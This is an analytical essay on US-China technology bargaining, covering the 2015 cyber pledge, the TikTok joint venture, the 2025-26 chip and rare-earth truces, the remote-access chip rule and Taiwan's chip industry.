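In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets, a finding that helped justify the first tariffs of the trade war. That December, the Justice Department charged two men with hacking for a group tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. According to the indictment, around 2014 the group began breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and it used that access to reach those companies' data.

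FireEye's count was falling in those years. An intruder who enters through a trusted service provider is hard to spot, so the charges make concealment a better explanation for the decline than it seemed in 2016. The charges also suggest that some of the hacking may have moved from the army to civilian spies.

American officials said the campaign violated the 2015 promise. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations fabricated and said the United States was notorious for spying on foreign governments, companies and individuals. The 2015 agreement included no way to settle such a dispute. The Americans would have had to reveal how they knew, and the Chinese would have had to open their intelligence agencies to inspection to prove they had not done it.

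The promise does not cover much of the state hacking that has worried Washington most since then. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies and kept access that it could use to cause disruption in a crisis. Another group, Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone companies. China denies responsibility for both. In October 2025, it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. If the accusations are true, none of these operations had much to do with helping a company compete.

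Companies remain targets too. In November 2025, the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about thirty organizations, including technology companies and chemical manufacturers. AI-enabled attacks became one reason for the 2026 talks.

### The case against TikTok

TikTok shows each user a stream of short videos. A recommendation algorithm picks each one, based largely on what that person has watched before. ByteDance, a Beijing-based company, developed the app and owned all of it until 2026.

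American officials worried about the data that TikTok collected and about who controlled its algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) notes that Chinese law requires companies to help with state intelligence work and to give the government access to private data. In court filings that Tucker (2024) reported for the Associated Press, the Justice Department alleged that TikTok could gather information on users in bulk based on their views on gun control, abortion and religion. It also said that TikTok's staff could use an internal system, Lark, to talk directly to ByteDance engineers in China.

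The worry about the algorithm was that Beijing could make ByteDance promote some videos and suppress others, for instance during an American election, and that users would have no way of noticing. These were mostly claims about what the Chinese government could do, and there was little public evidence that it had done it.

Congress banned TikTok from federal government devices in December 2022. A 2024 law prohibited app stores and hosting companies from carrying the app unless ByteDance gave up control in a "qualified divestiture". After the divestiture, owners from a "foreign adversary" such as China had to hold less than 20%. The American business also could not keep any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation in running the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

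The ban took effect on 19 January 2025. Trump suspended enforcement the next day and extended the suspension three times. On 25 September, in *Executive Order 14352* (2025), he declared that a framework agreement for a new American company met the law's conditions and resolved the security concerns. He gave the parties another 120 days to complete it. That period ended on 23 January 2026, the day TikTok announced the deal was done.

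### What ByteDance gave up and what it kept

The new company is called TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third. ByteDance and these affiliates therefore own about half of the company, although many of the investors are American.

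Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, holds one of the others. The announcement from TikTok USDS Joint Venture and Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis show how the owners divided the business.

| Part of the business | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| American users' data | The joint venture, on Oracle's servers in the United States |
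| Rights to the recommendation algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses a copy to the joint venture |
| Retraining the algorithm on American data | The joint venture, with Oracle helping to check the code |
| Decisions on which videos to remove | The joint venture |
| Advertising, online shopping and marketing | TikTok's existing American companies, which stayed with the global business |

The license is the main point of dispute. Senator Markey (2026), who had opposed the 2024 law because he wanted to keep TikTok online, wrote to the joint venture in May that the license was exactly the kind of continuing tie Congress had meant to cut. If ByteDance handed over a copy of the algorithm once and the joint venture now develops it alone, it is fairly easy to argue that the two companies do not cooperate in running it. If ByteDance keeps sending updates, that argument is much weaker. Markey asked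 which it was, and whether any data flowed back to ByteDance. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also found too little in the joint venture's announcement to judge whether the deal satisfied the law.

Markey also doubted that checking the code would work. In 2024 the Justice Department told a court that TikTok's software had an estimated two billion lines of code, which Oracle expected to take three years to review. AI models have since become much better at reading code, so a review may now be far quicker. But the department also objected that the same feature can pick videos for commercial or political reasons, and that reading the code will not show which use its owner intends. A faster review would not solve that problem. A Chinese update could also arrive as an urgent security fix, and the joint venture would then have to either install it unchecked or leave its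 users exposed while it reviewed the update.

The Atlantic Council's *TikTok's new ownership structure doesn't solve security concerns for Americans* argues that the deal changes little because TikTok was never a uniquely dangerous source of data. Brokers sell detailed profiles of Americans, including soldiers with money problems, often with little vetting of the buyers. China also runs influence campaigns on American-owned platforms. If that is right, even a complete sale would have left most of the danger. Still, the Atlantic Council accepts that Beijing would probably find it harder to influence the algorithm now than under full ByteDance ownership.

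The administration has treated the matter as closed. In July 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban on TikTok on government devices no longer covered the app's American version. The ban applies to apps from ByteDance or an entity it owns, and the office read "owned" to mean a controlling stake. The office's account of how the joint venture works relies on a letter from the venture's own general counsel.

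A senator called the Justice Department's TikTok decision "deeply concerning" (Combs, *Senator says US DOJ's TikTok decision is 'deeply concerning'*, 2026). The White House ended the ban on TikTok on government devices anyway, citing the app's new ownership (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). Experts quoted in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily took the reversal as proof that the restrictions had depended largely on ownership and geopolitics (*TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims*, 2026). They have a point about ownership, but the law was explicitly about ownership from the start.

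### How Beijing came to agree

China could have blocked a full sale. In 2020, it added recommendation technology like TikTok's to its list of exports that need government permission, and it maintained that the law required the algorithm to stay under Chinese control (Fortune, 2026). American law could force ByteDance to sell TikTok or leave the United States, but a full sale still needed Beijing's approval.

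The license let both governments keep their positions. ByteDance still owned the algorithm, so China had not surrendered it. An American-controlled company would retrain and run a copy, so Trump could say that China no longer controlled what Americans saw. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng agreed on the framework in trade talks in Madrid in mid-September 2025. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) describes the final structure as largely unchanged.

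ByteDance had reason to be content too. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) describes a deal that looks a lot like a plan the company had proposed years earlier.

It is hard to say what else China received for its consent. The TikTok talks were part of the larger bargaining over tariffs and exports that led to the Busan truce six weeks later, so any concession could have been made in return for several things. When the deal closed, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said only that China's position had been "consistent and clear."

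### Why these disputes were negotiable

Both deals were narrow. The 2015 promise covered only hacking for commercial gain, and Obama did not ask Xi to disband a hacking unit. The TikTok deal concerned one company's business in one country, and Trump did not ask for the engineers who had built the algorithm. Neither deal noticeably weakened either country in the next round of bargaining, so neither raised the commitment problem that makes rivals reluctant to sell each other advanced chips.

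In each case, the negotiators also found wording that both leaders could use in public, although it was vague where they disagreed. The phrase "commercial advantage" did not settle how to treat navigation software, and "qualified divestiture" left licenses open to dispute. The two sides might not have been able to agree on more exact wording. The vagueness mattered more for hacking, because new cases kept coming up and someone had to decide whether each one counted as hacking for commercial advantage.

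The two disputes differed in who had leverage. In 2015, most of the visible pressure came from Washington, which could spoil Xi's state visit by announcing sanctions. That threat lost some of its force once Xi had made the promise and gone home. With TikTok, each side could stop the other from getting what it wanted. Washington could shut the app down, though that would anger many of its roughly 170 million American users. Beijing could refuse to let the algorithm go, but both governments preferred licensing it to a shutdown.

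Both sides could also present each deal as a success. In the hacking deal, Obama got a promise that no Chinese leader had made to an American president before, while Xi got an undisturbed visit and a text that bound both countries equally. In the TikTok deal, Trump could tell the app's users that he had saved it, and the Chinese government could point out that a Chinese company had kept its technology and was still the largest single shareholder.

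The durability of each deal seems to have depended mostly on how much continuing restraint it required. To keep the 2015 promise, officials in many offices had to decide every day not to steal something useful, even though a violation would be hard to prove. ByteDance had to transfer its shares only once, and TikTok's data and servers are in the United States, where American officials and Oracle can examine them without sending an inspector to China. The algorithm is the exception, because any updates from ByteDance would require the kind of continuing trust that failed with hacking.

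Of the four levels, the 2015 understanding was a rule of conduct, with regular talks and a hotline. It never became a verified limit, and it was not a settlement, since the United States kept its sanctions powers and continued to charge Chinese hackers.

The TikTok deal comes closer to a settlement than anything else the two governments have agreed on in this competition. The United States has stopped enforcing its ban and allowed the app back on government phones. But some members of Congress do not accept the deal. The 2024 law is still in force, and Trump's order reserves his authority to issue new orders on TikTok if national security requires it.

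## The truces over AI chips and rare earths

The TikTok dispute could end because ByteDance had to hand over its shares only once. But factories and data centers keep needing more rare earths and chips, and a government that allows sales one month can stop them the next. Both governments stopped sales in 2025, and the damage pushed them into a truce at Busan that October. It now runs until 10 January 2027. Each government can still cut off the other's supplies, and both have spent the truce trying to depend less on each other.

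### The American chip controls

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. It granted few. Americans also needed a license to help Chinese factories produce such chips. The department said it imposed the rules because the Chinese armed forces could use the chips to design weapons and plan operations.

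The first version covered only chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia slowed down the links on its two best models and legally sold the results in China for about a year as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model underlying its breakthrough of early 2025. In October 2023, the department dropped the test for links and restricted chips by processing power instead, which ruled out both models. Nvidia then designed the H20. It has about a seventh of the H100's processing power but faster memory, so it was poor for training models but quite good for running them.

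Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest restrictions, describes US chip export controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022. For example, a January 2025 rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration then stopped sales of the H20 chip, but announced in May that it would not enforce the January rule.

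### China's controls on rare earths

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength in hot motors.

According to Chinese customs data, the country's exports of rare-earth magnets quickly fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, about a quarter of the amount a year earlier, and only 46 tonnes went to the United States. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. Washington retaliated by holding back chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After negotiators met in London in June, both sides began to let goods through, and magnet shipments to the United States rose to 353 tonnes that month.

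China had stopped an American assembly line in under two months, because carmakers use up magnets every day and had only small stocks. American chip controls work much more slowly, since a data center keeps running on the chips it already has. In a short dispute, China probably had more leverage, even though advanced chips may matter more to the balance of power in the long run.

The second round began in September. The US Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American technology. A listed company could avoid this requirement by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 30 September, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms.

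China answered on 9 October by requiring export licenses for five more rare earths, along with some processing equipment and battery materials, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) recounts. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad for the first time. A foreign manufacturer would need Beijing's permission to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The United States has long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips that use American technology. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100% tariff from 1 November.

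### What the Busan truce suspended

Trump and Xi met on 30 October, before the tariff and most of the new Chinese rules could take effect. Each country suspended its latest measures for a year, and China agreed to buy more soybeans. The truce therefore mostly paused measures that were only weeks old, and left the older controls on both sides in place.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
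| US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines (since 2022) | In force, with an exception for Nvidia's H200 |
| US rule on affiliates of listed firms (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese rare-earth and battery controls (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Part of China's controls on dual-use exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
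| US rule on rented computing power (November 2026) | In force since 19 November |

The two governments announced their latest extensions almost together. The American notice is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce published a short statement with no details on 9 November, a day before its own suspension ran out, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The date of 27 January comes from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and probably concerns China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China imposed that ban in December 2024, one day after an earlier round of American chip restrictions.

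The two sides described the truce differently. The White House said China would also issue general licenses amounting to the "de facto removal" of its older mineral controls. China's announcements suspended the October measures but left the April licensing in place. Beijing can therefore honor the truce as it understands it and still decide, license by license, how many magnets an American company gets. That may explain why rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level a year later.

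In DigiChina's assessment of the May summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes a broader pledge at Busan that neither government would take steps the other saw as a major escalation. The pledge has no fixed content, because each government judges the other's actions for itself. In October 2026, for instance, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's Commerce Ministry objected strongly, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Neither government treated the dispute as the end of the truce.

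### Licenses for the H20 and H200

The Busan truce left the chip controls in place, but Trump had already begun to loosen them. In July 2025 his administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly linked the decision to the talks on magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Many lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

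Nvidia sold few of its H20 chips because Beijing did not want them. Chinese regulators discouraged firms from buying the chip and summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in it, which the company denied. H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, very little for a company of Nvidia's size.

After the Busan summit, Trump offered China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing power. In January 2026, the administration began reviewing license applications for it case by case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, notes that the change also followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government now takes its share as a 25% tariff, due when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. Taxing imports avoids, or at least weakens, the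 constitutional objection.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up the deal again. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wrote in May that Chinese officials were split between "security hawks" and "development boosters." The boosters wanted to relieve a shortage of computing power, while the hawks accepted American chips only as a stopgap until China built up its own industry. Lee suggested watching actual shipments to see which side was winning.

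The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began to grant import licenses case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The figures as of November are below.

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American allowance for ten companies, if each got the maximum | 1,000,000 |
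| In storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval | About 600,000 |
| Obtained by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each |

Even if all ten companies had received 10,000 chips, that would have been a tenth of the maximum allowance, so by Lee's test the hawks were ahead.

Nvidia's accounts support this. It reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $27,000 per chip, the price in press reports from late 2025, that would be roughly 89,000 chips. The $2.4 billion can't cover all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since they would then have cost only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or someone else may own them.

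The stored chips are a huge amount of computing power for China to leave unused. An H200 matches an H100 in processing power, so 600,000 of them have more than seven times the processing power of Huawei's data center at Horinger. Companies cannot run them all in Hong Kong because the city lacks the electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Servers with that many H200s would draw close to 800 megawatts before cooling, about the output of a large power station generating unit.

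On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive a week earlier, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips and had included no sales of them in its forecast. She gave no reason. The halt in shipments is more informative than the forecast, because Nvidia had also expected no data-center revenue from China in August (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*) and then took in $2.4 billion.

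### The Board of Trade

At the May summit, the two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive" goods, and its first big task is a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of products (Reuters, *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods*, 2026). The sociologist Junmin Wang argues in the DigiChina forum that regular talks could at least stop either side from surprising the other and wrecking the truce.

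The board's first test did not go well. Ng reports that the board first met, by video, on 13 November and that Washington announced new chip restrictions three days later. Chips were outside the board's remit, so it had no obvious way to deal with the restrictions.

The Board of Investment may matter more for technology. Cory Combs of Trivium China expects it to decide in practice what counts as sensitive, because it will handle borderline cases such as batteries. Chinese firms make the best ones, and American carmakers want them, but the same batteries can power an AI data center. Combs suggests that a Chinese company might license the chemistry or even build a factory in the United States without controlling the electronics or software. The Treasury will chair the American side, and he thinks it is more open to such bargains than other agencies are.

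### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company can use American chips without owning them. For example, it can rent computing power over the internet from a data center in Malaysia and train a model there. The chips never enter China, so the older controls did not clearly apply.

The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule on 16 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that the supplier knows will give significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data center that already has such customers must get a license by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand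 or Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. American companies building there are exempt if they report what they ship.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 chips at one data center or a group of linked ones. Training a frontier model takes many thousands. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips at each of several unlinked sites, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

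Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or suggest purchases, are exempt because the bureau does not regard them as the same kind of threat. The exemption helps companies like ByteDance, but it brings back the dual-use problem, since a customer can rent chips to recommend videos and also use them to train a language model. The operator will have to know its customers' work fairly well to tell the two uses apart.

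The politics behind the rule show how closely the truce and the controls are connected. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department acted too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he could see both sides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. Bessent, who negotiates the truce with He Lifeng, therefore runs a department that helped write the toughest chip restriction since the truce began.

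China's Commerce Ministry said that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension that now ends on 27 January. Beijing evidently did not want to lose the truce over the rule, at least not before the presidents' next meeting.

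### Why the truce does not become a settlement

The truce holds because each side can hurt the other and neither can quickly find another supplier. Suppose a cutoff costs a country C per month. If the country needs T months to find new suppliers and has S months of stock, the threat is worth roughly

C × (T − S).

If a country needs 36 months to replace a supply and has three months of stock, the threat is worth 33C. If it uses a truce to cut the replacement time to 18 months and build up nine months of stock, the threat falls by nearly three-quarters, to 9C, although the country still depends on its rival.

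Both governments are trying to bring about that change. In July 2025 the Pentagon took a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it about $110 per kilogram for its main product for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. With this support the company plans to make about 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, starting its main new plant in 2028. If the plan succeeds, that output could replace about a sixth of the roughly 58,000 tonnes China exported in 2024. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will be harder to replace, because China refines nearly all of them. Triolo doubts that the United States can end its dependence quickly or cheaply.

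China has further to go with chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls were working, and other estimates were much higher. According to press reports that autumn, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has 0.76 times the processing power of an H100, so together they would provide less than the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Some of Huawei's earlier chips contained parts obtained from Taiwan through an intermediary, so they are little evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, which was expected to produce working chips between 2028 and 2030.

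This helps explain the H200s in Hong Kong. If ByteDance and Tencent can buy all the Nvidia chips they want, they will buy fewer from Huawei, leaving Huawei with less money and experience to make better ones. Imports would increase China's computing power but delay the day when it can do without them. The Pentagon's price guarantee likewise protects an American producer from trade that the truce allows, since cheap Chinese magnets could otherwise bankrupt it.

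This also makes a longer agreement difficult. The country that can first do without the other will have less reason to renew the truce, and both governments know it. This is a mild form of Fearon's commitment problem, with sanctions in place of war. Neither side can promise that it will still want the bargain once it no longer needs the other's goods. A short truce requires much less trust. The Busan truce paused the newest measures for a year, but the next extension was for two months. Bessent said he was looking for a "bigger deal" without committing to one, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, and complained that China was buying the promised soybeans but not enough other farm goods. China said the extra time would help the talks, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

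### Whether the controls should be negotiable

American officials used to insist that the chip controls were not negotiable. Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's Commerce secretary, told her Chinese hosts in 2023 that she would not negotiate over national security. The November rule supports that view, warning that a rival could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. If that is right, it would be odd to loosen the controls in exchange for soybean purchases. Many members of Congress want to take the choice away from the president. The House has passed a bill on remote access, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China.

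Trading the controls also poses a practical problem. China can refuse a rare-earth license the day after the chips arrive, but the seller cannot take back the chips, which keep working for years. Concessions on chips would therefore have to come in small installments, each in return for something China had already delivered. If Beijing gets chips by withholding rare-earth magnets, it also has a reason to withhold them again.

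Those who would trade the controls answer that the controls are losing value anyway. If Huawei can make a chip close to an H200 in five years, permission to buy an H200 is worth much more now than it will be then. Triolo thinks both governments have overused their supply chains as weapons, with each control provoking another. He would rather bring China into some shared defense of critical networks against AI attacks. Lee sees a chance of this because Chinese officials fear that American companies will build powerful hacking models, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Beijing might therefore accept rules on misuse in return for some protection.

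The companies involved have a commercial interest in the chip controls. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang, whose company was selling the chips, called the controls a failure in 2025.

In practice, Washington has been negotiating over its export controls since at least mid-2025. It allowed sales of the H20 chip to China during the talks on magnets, and it suspended the affiliates rule when China suspended its own measures. The stronger criticism of these deals is that the United States got minerals, farm purchases and calm, but no limit on how China develops or uses AI. No deal has yet properly tested whether China would accept such limits in exchange for chips.

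China sees the controls as an attempt to contain it. Xi said in 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were trying to contain, encircle and suppress China. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to hold back Chinese high-tech industry. He also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction," meaning American rules that bind companies in other countries, though China's suspended rare-earth rules would also bind companies abroad.

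This view makes a deal harder to reach. If the controls are an injury, lifting them only restores what China should have had from the start, and Beijing owes nothing in return. But an American president who sees them as a valuable security measure will expect a large concession for lifting them. China's refusal of the H200s also suggests that it wants these chips less than it wants chipmaking machines, which Washington has not offered.

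### Whether the controls have slowed China

Export controls have had their clearest effect on manufacturing. Without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The 2022 rules explain only part of this effect, because ASML had never been able to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. The Dutch government had withheld a license since 2019 under American pressure.

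Chinese developers have also said they lack computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. DeepSeek had little reason to invent this weakness. Lee also says Chinese AI companies need foreign chips for some work that domestic chips cannot yet do.

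The effect on the models is harder to find. If each year the computation used for the best models grows fourfold and better methods cut the amount needed for a given result to a third, effective computing power grows about twelvefold a year. Both figures are close to estimates that Epoch AI has published. At that rate, a country with a ninth of its rival's computing power should be between ten and eleven months behind (log 9 / log 12, or 0.88 of a year). Yet Chinese open models trail the best public American ones by about three months overall and six to seven in cybersecurity.

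The calculation is crude. Unreleased American models may be further ahead, and the relevant figure is the computing power behind each country's largest projects, not the national total. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers have made up for much of the shortage. They learn from published research and from the answers of American models, and they also use smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips entered China illegally in 2024, with a best guess of around 140,000. Renting chips abroad may have provided more computing power than smuggling, and counts of chips inside China don't include it.

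Since August 2026, Beijing has been keeping out hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington has approved, so part of China's present shortage is its own choice. The American controls still influence that choice, because fear of another cutoff is a large part of why Beijing wants its companies to buy from Huawei.

The evidence suggests that the controls have deprived China of a good deal of computing power, probably delayed its progress in AI by some months, and given it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The rule on rented computing power may allow a better estimate of the controls' effect. If the rule works, Chinese developers will lose much of their access to American chips abroad after 17 February 2027, and their models should fall further behind over the following year. If their models remain three months behind, the controls matter less than either government seems to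 believe.

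## Taiwan's chip factories and other matters two governments cannot settle alone

The H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong come from the factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese company that also makes nearly all the AI chips in American data centers. China claims Taiwan, a self-governed island of 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. American law obliges the United States to help the island defend itself, but official policy leaves open whether American forces would fight. Taiwan is the most likely cause of any war between the United States and China, but no Taiwanese official takes part in their talks.

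Bloomberg Economics (2026) thinks war is probably not imminent, because a failed invasion could be catastrophic for China's Communist Party. But it thinks the risk keeps rising as China's forces grow stronger and Taiwanese voters lose interest in unification.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, run from 62% to 97%. Bloomberg Economics gave the lowest, which is for factory capacity in 2024. An older Rhodium Group estimate is 92%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the highest in January 2026, when he told the World Economic Forum that a blockade would be "an economic apocalypse." The New York Times, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, noted that he was slightly overstating industry estimates.

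The estimates probably differ in large part because analysts count different chips. Intel and Samsung run advanced factories outside Taiwan, but they make few AI chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that Taiwan makes virtually all AI chips. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to the supply of chips for laptops and phones, and the higher figures are a better guide to the supply for data centers.

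### What a blockade or a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics modeled a blockade and a war, each lasting a year. In both, it assumed that factories using chips would cut output in line with the fall in chip supply, since a car that lacks one chip cannot leave the assembly line. A blockade would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of the less advanced ones. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, all trade between the United States and China ends, and fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. Both scenarios include a shock to financial markets.

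| Economy | Fall in GDP in a war | Fall in GDP in a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (an assumption based on other modern wars) | 12.5% |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

A real blockade would probably end well within a year, because one side would break it or back down. Stockpiles could also reduce the losses. But the American figures leave out the loss of Chinese magnets and minerals, and a crash in AI shares could do more damage than was modeled. If every factory that needs chips had to stop, the war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP.

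Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of the world's output. Even if they all lost 75% of their production, the most that Bloomberg Economics assumes for any of them, the direct loss would be about 4% of world GDP. More than half of the cost of a war over Taiwan would therefore come from suppliers losing their customers, disrupted trade and falling markets. Moving chip factories out of Taiwan would reduce the cost of a war, but it would still be very high.

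An earlier study, written in 2022 by the consulting firm McKinsey for the American chip industry's trade association, estimated higher losses. It stayed confidential until the New York Times investigation, which World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* reprinted. McKinsey estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 11% in the United States and 16% in China. It expected many large American technology companies to keep going for several months on the chips they had, whereas Bloomberg Economics expects inventories to run out within weeks. In both studies, China loses more than the United States.

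### Factories outside Taiwan

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC has made 4-nanometer chips in Arizona since late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. It has mass-produced 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan since late 2025. A second Arizona factory should start making 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

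TSMC plans to build much more in the United States than it has so far. In July 2026 it raised its American investment to $265 billion, for a total of twelve factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Once the announced factories are complete, Arizona should have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. But TSMC also plans to build thirteen advanced plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad, so Taiwan's output will keep growing even as its share of production falls. Taiwan's economy minister said in July that the United States was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

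American customers had little reason to hurry to buy American-made chips. These chips cost over 25% more, and a company that pays extra for them gains nothing over its rivals until there is a blockade, which would hurt its rivals too. A McKinsey partner told the Times that executives reason this way and so do nothing. Many chips made in Arizona still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks that building a comparable industry would probably take decades.

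China depends on Taiwan's chip factories more for phones than for AI. TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips for most Chinese designers in late 2024 under American pressure, and Beijing itself has held up the H200s, so a cutoff would do China's AI companies little further harm. Among phone makers, Huawei has its own supply chain, but Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo mostly use processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) quotes analysts who expect China's AI industry to stop being short of computing power within 24 to 36 months. That would leave the United States more dependent on Taiwan for AI than China is.

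### The silicon shield

Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield* popularized the idea that chips protect Taiwan, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank. China would hesitate to attack factories that its own economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend them. On the estimates above, a war would cost China 11% to 16% of its GDP. Capturing the factories would not prevent this loss, because they depend on foreign parts, software and engineers. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced lithography machines.

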